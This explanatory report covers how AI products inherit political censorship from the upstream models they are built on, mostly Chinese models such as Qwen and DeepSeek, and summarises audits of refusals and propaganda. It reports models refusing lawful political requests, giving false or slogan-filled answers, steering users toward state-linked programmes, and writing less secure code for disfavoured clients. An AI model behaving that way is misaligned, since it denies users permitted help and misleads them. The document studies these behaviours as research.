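# How AI products inherit political values and censorship from the models they are built on

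## How AI products are built on other companies' models

Many AI products run on a language model that a different company trained. The product's maker may use the model unchanged or train it further first. Either way, the product starts with the other company's decisions about which questions to answer and how, and some of those decisions are political. Much of the research on this concerns Chinese models, because many of them refuse or deflect questions on subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and because developers around the world now build on them.

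One example is NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that the Malaysian company Zetrix AI Berhad built on DeepSeek V3. Staff at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, gave technical help. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues asked NurAI in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country" and received a balanced reply. When they mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times, a stock phrase of Chinese officials. They attributed the change to DeepSeek's original training. They usually asked a question three times if the first answer looked doubtful, so the case shows that the original wording can resurface, but not how often.

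### What the upstream developer supplies

DeepSeek V3 is the upstream model in this chain, meaning a released model on which someone else builds a product or another model. Like other large language models, it consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine the next word in a reply. V3 has 671 billion of them. Training adjusts them in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word better. The resulting pretrained checkpoint has learned grammar and many facts, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns the checkpoint into a model that answers questions. The developer trains it on sample conversations, scores its replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Models learn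 most of their refusals at this stage.

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The training data and code for these open-weight models usually stay private.

Whoever runs a model also surrounds it with a serving layer of filters, hidden instructions and other software. This layer includes the system prompt, which is text the host places before the user's message to set the model's name, tone or task without changing its weights. Users normally cannot see this text.

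The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Engineers often use it for a pretrained checkpoint. In news reports, and in the "base_model" label on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, it means whatever model a builder started from. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, listed 19 models that six companies in Japan had made from Chinese originals. Their "base model" column includes both Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained checkpoint from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. A company that starts from the Instruct version inherits Alibaba's refusals and other post-trained behavior, while a company that starts from the checkpoint avoids most of what Alibaba taught in post-training. Even a checkpoint may carry some political slant, since China's content rules also cover training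 text.

### Methods of building, and what a restriction must survive

A wrapper is a product that uses another company's model without changing its weights. The company building it writes a system prompt, may connect a search engine or its own documents, puts its name on the interface and passes each question to the model. Only the new instructions and the retrieved text can override a political restriction the model has learned. The original developer's filters also apply if the wrapper uses that developer's API, but not if the company runs the weights on its own servers.

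Fine-tuning changes the weights, by continuing the training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The product is a derivative model. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight, while a cheaper method freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output. Adapters are the commoner choice among people who build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models: a dataset on Hugging Face from June 2026 sorts 134,553 Qwen derivatives by method, and 94,320 of them, or 70 percent, are adapters. (The dataset appears to count image generators as well as language models, so the share for chatbots alone may differ.)

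Whether a political restriction survives fine-tuning depends a good deal on the training examples. Colville and colleagues mention a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages, both built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on contracts and court rulings is unlikely to change a model's answer about Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. A builder who wants a different answer has to know about the problem and pay for extra training. Colville and colleagues think the cost discourages most builders from doing this thoroughly.

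Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with more text, usually to improve the model's command of a language or a field. Ito and Takaguchi report that Japanese companies typically take a Qwen model and train it on a large Japanese corpus of web pages, Wikipedia, out-of-copyright literature from the online library Aozora Bunko, and sometimes private text. Fine-tuning commonly follows, though companies rarely disclose the details. The model keeps its architecture and much of its earlier knowledge, but all its weights can change. A restriction is less likely to survive this than narrow fine-tuning, because the new text may describe the events it covers in terms that the upstream developer would have filtered out. The restriction may still survive if nothing in the corpus bears on how the model should respond to a direct question.

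Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores rather than examples to copy. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Builders use the method heavily for programming and mathematics, where software can check the result. Training starts with the upstream model's abilities and improves some of them. If the scores depend only on whether a program runs, they never reward or penalise an answer about Tibet, so training can affect a restriction on that topic only as a side effect.

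In distillation, a builder trains a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, without using the teacher's weights. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using about 800,000 samples to train six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The teacher's restrictions can pass to the student only if they appear in the answers the builder selects, and a set containing only mathematics problems would include no explicit political refusals. The student may also keep political habits from its own earlier training. The Japanese company Lightblue, for example, adapted one of DeepSeek's six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to Japanese. Lightblue's model has weights derived from Alibaba's and was trained partly on examples from DeepSeek, so either company could be the source of a political habit in it.

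### Kinds of censorship

Hard censorship is a refusal, an error message or a canned reply to a political question. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it replied that it could not answer. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it gave a paragraph of official slogans on reunification. In both cases R1 skipped the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers. Of some 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, 97.3 percent drew a canned reply like the one on Taiwan, and 2.7 percent drew an open refusal. A test that searches for phrases like "I cannot answer" would therefore miss nearly all of this censorship.

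Soft censorship is an answer that omits, plays down or distorts key facts. Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. It gave no figure, citing the need to avoid "speculation", and instead described the government's swift response and its later work on school buildings. Soft censorship is harder to establish than a refusal, because a model can also leave out a fact it never learned. The evidence of censorship is stronger when the same model gives the fact when asked in another language or with different wording.

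Information guidance (*yulun daoxiang* in Chinese) is the Chinese state's practice of steering opinion by choosing what people hear, as well as by withholding information. Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. In six separate prompts, its first suggestion was a "South Xinjiang Study Tour" involving Beijing Normal University, which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity for foreigners. If this was guidance, it lay in which programme the model listed first, since it withheld nothing the user had asked for. The link to the state is circumstantial, as the researchers could not establish a definite connection between the provincial government and the tour's other organiser, Hong Kong Baptist University.

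### Political restrictions and ordinary safety refusals

Nearly all commercial models refuse some requests, such as instructions for making explosives, so a count of refusals on Chinese topics can include some that other companies' models would also make. Naseh and colleagues separate these by comparing R1 with a set of reference models from other companies. They call it "global censorship" when R1 and the reference models all refuse, and "local censorship" when R1 refuses or gives an inaccurate answer in line with its owner's policies while the reference models answer normally.

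Separating political censorship from ordinary caution changes results considerably. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of the prompts in one existing collection of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. Many of the questions asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. Anyone who ran the collection only on a Chinese model would have recorded much ordinary caution as political censorship.

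To build a cleaner set, Naseh and colleagues gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with GPT-4o, drawing the topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because of this selection, the set can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general, but it can be used to test whether another model censors the same prompts.

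The method is also biased, because all three filtering models come from American companies. Any political reticence that American developers share would be counted as global and missed. Conversely, a general norm can be mistaken for political censorship. Ito and Takaguchi put 300 questions from a Chinese government-linked test to several models, and Meta's Llama 2 13B refused or hedged on 21.3 percent. One question asked how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to stir up support for Uyghur independence. A model might decline it because it involves false information or because it concerns the Uyghurs. Ito and Takaguchi conclude that the boundary between political censorship and general social norms is ambiguous. The most informative test of a derivative model compares it with both its upstream model and an unrelated one, on questions that ask for nothing harmful.

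### How much reuse there is

According to Colville and colleagues, 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Qwen at 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. The 39 and 69 percent figures are not strictly comparable, because the report counts only derivatives of about 1,500 models that it tracks, and only those with more than five downloads. Alibaba also released Qwen3.5 in February, which may have raised that month's figure. The report's longer-run finding, that Qwen has held at least 40 percent since May 2025, is safer to rely on.

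Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000, which was more than Google and Meta had combined. By August its count was 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Alibaba claims over 300,000, a discrepancy that the technology news site TNW notes in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

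Few of these derivatives are products. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and many are experiments. Wrappers don't appear in the counts because they create no new model. Better evidence on wrappers comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31 percent of that traffic and Xiaomi 27 percent, while in the derivative counts for February all Chinese developers other than Alibaba contributed roughly one percentage point. A likely reason is that few companies can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so they use it unchanged, whereas Alibaba's small Qwen models are cheap to retrain.

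Spending data show a smaller shift among American businesses. According to figures from the payments company Ramp, 6.1 percent of businesses that spend on AI paid for a platform serving open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). Those platforms also carry American models. Hugging Face names Airbnb among the established companies that have become more involved with open models, and the coding tool Cursor among the products that support them.

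### Why developers choose these models

Price is the most obvious attraction. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, its API cost a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparable coding performance, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Developers could also download the weights for free. Having the weights also gives a company more control, since it can fine-tune the model for its own products and be surer that its data won't be used to train a competitor's model.

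Ito and Takaguchi found that Japanese companies favoured Qwen partly because its licence allows commercial use, while Llama's restricts monthly usage. Many Chinese developers choose licences that do not require builders to name the model they built on, so customers may not know which model a product uses.

The Japanese companies also used Qwen because it handled Japanese well from early on. Colville and colleagues report that its models beat similar ones from OpenAI and Meta on multilingual tests despite their small size. For a start-up in Kampala or Osaka, that can matter more than a top score in English. Alibaba also offers Qwen in many sizes, including some that run on modest hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral, by Lambert and Brand's count.

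ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie in 2023, China specialists predicted that political controls would keep Chinese models from competing abroad. But the controls seem to have caused few problems for most builders. A company that wants a model to sort invoices or search case law may never ask it about Tiananmen, and so may never learn how it would answer.

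## Audits of upstream models from China, Russia and the West

A product can inherit political restrictions only if its upstream model has them. To check for these restrictions, researchers give several models the same political questions or requests and compare the answers. They have found the strongest restrictions in Chinese models, whose developers work under detailed content rules. Russian and American models also refuse or omit some political content, though on different subjects and for less obvious reasons.

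### China's content rules

Since 15 August 2023, public AI services in China have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as an extension of China's older system of internet censorship, in which companies do the censoring and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can fine or close those that censor too little. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before launch.

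Two technical standards turn these principles into a pass-or-fail test for companies. TC260-003 dates from February 2024, and its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions covering risks that include politics, discrimination and intellectual-property violations. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of them, either by refusing or by answering within state-approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions in the set. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes the names of top leaders and words such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

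The keyword lists and the harmless questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks companies probably write the questions themselves. A company could keep its false refusals under 5 percent by choosing questions unrelated to politics, even if its model refused harmless questions about elections or religion. The standards also allow a model to give an official answer instead of refusing, so a developer can comply by training it to repeat the government's position.

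By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the CAC. The regulator also checks on companies after launch. It says that in a campaign between April and July 2025, it got the AI company Baichuan to stop using questionable data sources and got other firms to improve their blocking of political and pornographic material. The rules thus affect both the text models are trained on and the answers users see.

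These duties apply to services for the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve that public, and reports finding no provision specifically on publishing a model's weights. (Pan and Xu's description of the Measures seems broader, since they say every Chinese model needs government approval before release.) A company in Nairobi that runs Qwen on its own servers for Kenyan customers therefore has no duty under the Measures to censor it. If the model still refuses to discuss Tiananmen, that is probably because Alibaba trained one model for everyone instead of a separate version for foreigners.

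### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine widely used models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, and ChatGLM, a model with academic origins, 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent.

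Some of the answers were false. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. A reply about Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But the Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy than in how often they refused to answer. Baichuan and ChatGLM, both Chinese, gave completely inaccurate answers about 8 percent of the time, which is within the American range.

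Chinese models might differ from American ones for reasons other than government rules, such as their training text or what their customers want. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, though a general lack of skill or money would have affected those answers too. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect, refused least of the four. These results fit deliberate compliance with the rules but don't prove it, since the study only compares existing models and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

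Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and three of their four Chinese models date from that year, but tests of newer models have also found heavy censorship. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put the same questions in Chinese to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that an AI judge marked the answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions, or 87 percent, as censored. Interpretic publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed, so it has an interest in a high figure, and it has not said which model it used as the judge.

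The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, and that in the rest the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. A few days later, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* cited new research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The article named Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen.

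### Which requests trigger a restriction

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of requests that differed only in the place they named, to separate political restrictions from ordinary caution. Each request asked for help with lawful, non-violent political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Some asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition campaign, while others only asked for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The researchers sent 216 requests in English to each of ten models: four Chinese, four American and two small open-weight ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

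Requests refused, in percent, by the place named:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Changing Beijing to Washington in the same request cut the Chinese models' refusals from 86 to 24 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, wrote a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution cannot explain the difference. The American models also refused many more requests about China than about other places, though at about a quarter of the Chinese models' rate.

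The Chinese models were more sensitive to whether a request involved organising people than to whether it criticised the government. They refused 60 percent of requests to organise and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors also tended to leave criticism online but remove posts that could bring people together.

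But the models apply this priority crudely. They refused 42 percent of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests rather than answer them, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of this criticism as non-mobilising. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. So the models can distinguish criticism from organising but often refuse both. The researchers suggest that developers may restrict too much because allowing too much is legally riskier, though they could not test this.

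CEIAS tested whether Chinese positions turned up in answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5) 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The subjects ranged from cuisine and geography to protests and religious freedom. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant that material about China had largely replaced material about the country in question, and a 3 meant that the answer barely dealt with the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

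When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. It changed the subject in a similar way in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. The topic mattered more than the country, and it made no difference whether the country was China's partner or its rival. On questions about political opposition, Kimi changed the subject 69 percent of the time and DeepSeek 19 percent. All four models answered clearly about food, geography and most economic subjects.

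Liu and colleagues asked models for practical help and found that refusals varied greatly with the country named. This seems to contradict the CEIAS finding, but CEIAS asked for information and counted unwanted Chinese material, not refusals. Liu and colleagues also found some spillover, since the Chinese models refused 24 percent of requests about foreign democracies and the American models refused none.

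Taiwan was a special case in the CEIAS test, where 81 percent of the 160 answers about it scored 2 or 3, including some about food. Qwen seldom inserted Chinese positions on other topics but did so in 97.5 percent of its answers on Taiwan. It began a reply about the national cuisine by stating that Taiwan belongs to China.

CEIAS asked each model each question only once and tested no Western models. A Western comparison would help in judging milder cases, though it is hardly necessary for an answer about Australia that praises the Chinese Communist Party. CEIAS also sent the questions through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions, so the results may not hold for the model weights alone.

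### The language of the question

CEIAS repeated its test in Mandarin a few weeks later. On the ten most sensitive topics, three of the four models inserted Chinese positions far more often than they had in English.

Answers scoring 2 or 3 on these topics, in percent:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

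Someone who tested GLM-5 only in English would have thought it nearly free of the problem. Such a difference between languages need not come from a lack of knowledge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including some on Tiananmen, but refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

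Chinese is not always the stricter language, though. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, naming China still raised the Chinese models' refusals, but by about 42 points less than in English. Part of the reason is that the models refused less openly. They deflected 23 percent of the political requests, for instance by sending the user to official channels or by hedging so heavily that the answer was of little use. In English they did so only 2 percent of the time. Counting deflections as refusals narrows the difference between the languages without removing it. (These Chinese-language figures are preliminary.)

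The China Media Project, in *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, asked Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages opinion, while the English answer kept closer to the leadership's priorities. A single question shows only that exceptions exist. The English answer may differ because Alibaba trained the model to give English speakers a particular message, which would be information guidance in the strict sense.

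Most audits cover only English and Chinese, so they provide little evidence about how a product behaves in Malay or Swahili. In May 2025, SpeechMap, a public testing project, also tested Finnish and found that Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, to some extent in English, and less consistently in Finnish. Restrictions may therefore be weaker in languages for which the developer supplied few examples, but results from one model and one small language are weak evidence for a general rule.

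### Political effects on computer code

Political context in a request can affect the code a model writes, which matters to builders who make software for organisations that the Chinese government dislikes, even if they never ask the model about Taiwan. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50 percent, as CEIAS reports.

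Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models, ran a similar test on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct in October 2026. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, with user registration, login and storage of private text, and changed only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client. It then attacked the applications with standard tools. Attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications written for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those written for a neutral client.

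Hirundo calculates that each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. But Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 it tried, and choosing a task this way tends to exaggerate the effect. Hirundo also sells the kind of repair that its results support. The test cannot show whether anyone intended the gaps. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

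### Russian models

Researchers have studied Russian models less than Chinese ones. In the fullest comparison, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from five countries to describe 2,371 political figures. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, and each model received it in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals.

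Both Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, most often about people born in Russia, and many of their refusals were canned replies. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that the internet has many sites with information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. A fixed message like this probably comes from the serving layer rather than the weights. But YandexGPT also generated refusals in its own words more often than most models, which suggests that training also made it refuse.

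Noels and colleagues looked for soft censorship by comparing what the models said about each person. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned a crime or an achievement, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan were among the models that left out the most. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out about them. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about other people.

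The measure has two weaknesses. Models that give shorter answers, such as YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan, omit more. And because most of the models were Western, the consensus may reflect what Western models tend to mention. The problem is worse for people born in China, since the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of 57 figures. The refusal results are more reliable, although they describe models from 2024.

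### American and European models

Noels and colleagues applied the same tests to Western models. Gemini with Google's default safety filters refused more than any other Western model, most often when asked about people born in the United States and other developed countries. The model from Mistral, a French company, had the second-highest refusal rate among Western models and refused most in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Claude also ranked alongside YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan for omissions and, like them, tended to give short answers.

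A later test found that American models refused more often when asked to criticize leaders of countries that restrict such speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in five restrictive countries (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and five freer ones. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the first group and 14 percent about the second, according to *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers ran the tests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

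Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about the king of Thailand, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. Each model's score is rough because it had five attempts per leader. The 34 percent average is not purely American because the ten models included DeepSeek.

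Llama 4 Maverick is the most important case for inheritance because it is an open-weight model, so other companies can build products on it. It wrote every flyer requested about Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president Erdogan, but refused all five requests about each of Xi, the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia. In one refusal, it said that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A company that chose Llama to avoid Chinese censorship could still end up with a model that will not help criticise Xi.

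The language of a question also affects how American models answer it. In a study published in *Nature*, researchers put the same political questions to Claude and GPT models in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent. The researchers trace this partly to Chinese state media in the models' training data. They found the same tendency in other countries with little press freedom, where the models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

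Some newer American models show no special reluctance to help with criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models helped with claims critical of China and how often they helped with harmless political claims. The two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped with 83 percent of the claims critical of China and 70 percent of the harmless ones, so its refusals seem to reflect a general caution about politics. This contrasts with Claude Sonnet 4's refusals over Xi, but the two tests used different requests, and Opus 5 is a later model.

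In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 conversational models 11 political orientation tests. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre on domestic politics. Five pretrained checkpoints did not show this lean, which would suggest that the lean comes from post-training, but their answers were too incoherent for Rozado to draw a conclusion.

A lean of this kind can also affect what a model refuses to write. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* found that Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro were much more likely to refuse to write election disinformation when told to adopt a right-wing persona than a left-wing one. Refusing more often for one side is a political difference, even though refusing disinformation is ordinary safety behaviour. Llama 2 and Gemma are open-weight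 models, so others could have built this difference into their own products. All these models are now old. Anthropic has since reported that Claude scored 94 percent for political even-handedness on a test Anthropic designed itself.

### How the choice of method changes the result

Pan and Xu used keywords to detect refusals. People first read answers and picked out phrases typical of refusals, and a program then searched for these phrases in answers of up to 100 characters. This method is practical for 100 conversations per question, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it misses long answers made up of slogans, so they also measured length and accuracy separately.

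Human readers catch propaganda and factual errors that a count of refusals misses. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reviewers read 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. Qwen answered the questions, so it would have looked open by that measure, but the reviewers found Communist Party propaganda in 94 percent of its answers. They found propaganda in 78 percent of DeepSeek's answers and factual errors in 34 percent. Reading is slow, however, and 32 answers per model leave a wide margin of error.

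Most recent audits use an AI judge, which can read thousands of answers and recognise evasion as well as refusal. This may be one reason why Interpretic reported 87 percent censorship for Qwen3.8, while Pan and Xu had found 36 percent refusals for DeepSeek with questions from the same set. The models also differ, and Interpretic left out the less sensitive questions, so the two figures do not show how much of the difference is due to the judge.

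AI judges also make mistakes. The one that Noels and colleagues used recorded a refusal when Gemini, asked about Michael Collins, replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every answer and checked the results against human coding of 480 answers. The AI verdicts scored 0.94 for agreement with the human ones, and the two human coders scored 0.89 with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A well-tested AI judge can therefore be as reliable as a person on a yes-or-no question about refusal. CEIAS's scale of 0 to 3 calls for finer judgement, and CEIAS reports no comparison with human coding.

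A model's measured refusal rate can depend as much on the questions as on the scoring. Llama 2 refused or hedged on about a fifth of Ito and Takaguchi's questions, some of which asked for something harmful, but it refused less than 3 percent of Pan and Xu's, which mostly asked for facts. Each figure is valid for its own set of questions, not as a general refusal rate for Llama 2.

The choice of models to compare can also change the result. Besides their experiment with place names, Liu and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American models refused harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and equally harmful requests with no political content. The gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this is weak evidence of political censorship. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o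 and Gemini, and about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least as large. Changing the place name in a request and giving it to the same model again avoids this problem, because each model is compared with itself.

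## Restrictions in the model and restrictions in the hosted service

A wrapper inherits any political restrictions in the weights of its upstream model. It may also inherit filters and hidden instructions from whoever runs that model. Audits of hosted models often measure all of these together. For example, Liu and colleagues counted error messages from Alibaba's platform as refusals by Qwen, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the software around them. The difference matters to builders because a filter affects only the service that runs it, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

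What a wrapper inherits, by where its upstream model runs:

| Where the model runs | Restrictions in the weights | The developer's filters | Other possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder's own servers | Yes | No | None, unless the builder adds them |
| The developer's API | Yes | Yes, if the API has any | The developer's hidden instructions |
| Another company's cloud | Yes | No | The cloud company's filters or instructions |
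| A router such as OpenRouter | Yes | Only if the router sends the request to the developer | The host's filters or instructions |

### Filters in Chinese chat services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters on five chat websites in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and asked each one five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They used a program to type the questions into the websites and decrypted the traffic between browser and server to read text that the browser received but did not leave on the screen.

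When Qwen was asked who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the website ended up showing only a warning about inappropriate content. The model had answered normally and a separate filter had removed the answer, so a refusal on the screen does not prove that the model itself refused.

Questions that each service blocked in at least one of five runs, in percent:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
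|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Kimi | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Doubao | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The filters covered English almost as thoroughly as Chinese. They also worked much the same way when the researchers connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, although China's rules for generative AI protect only the public in mainland China.

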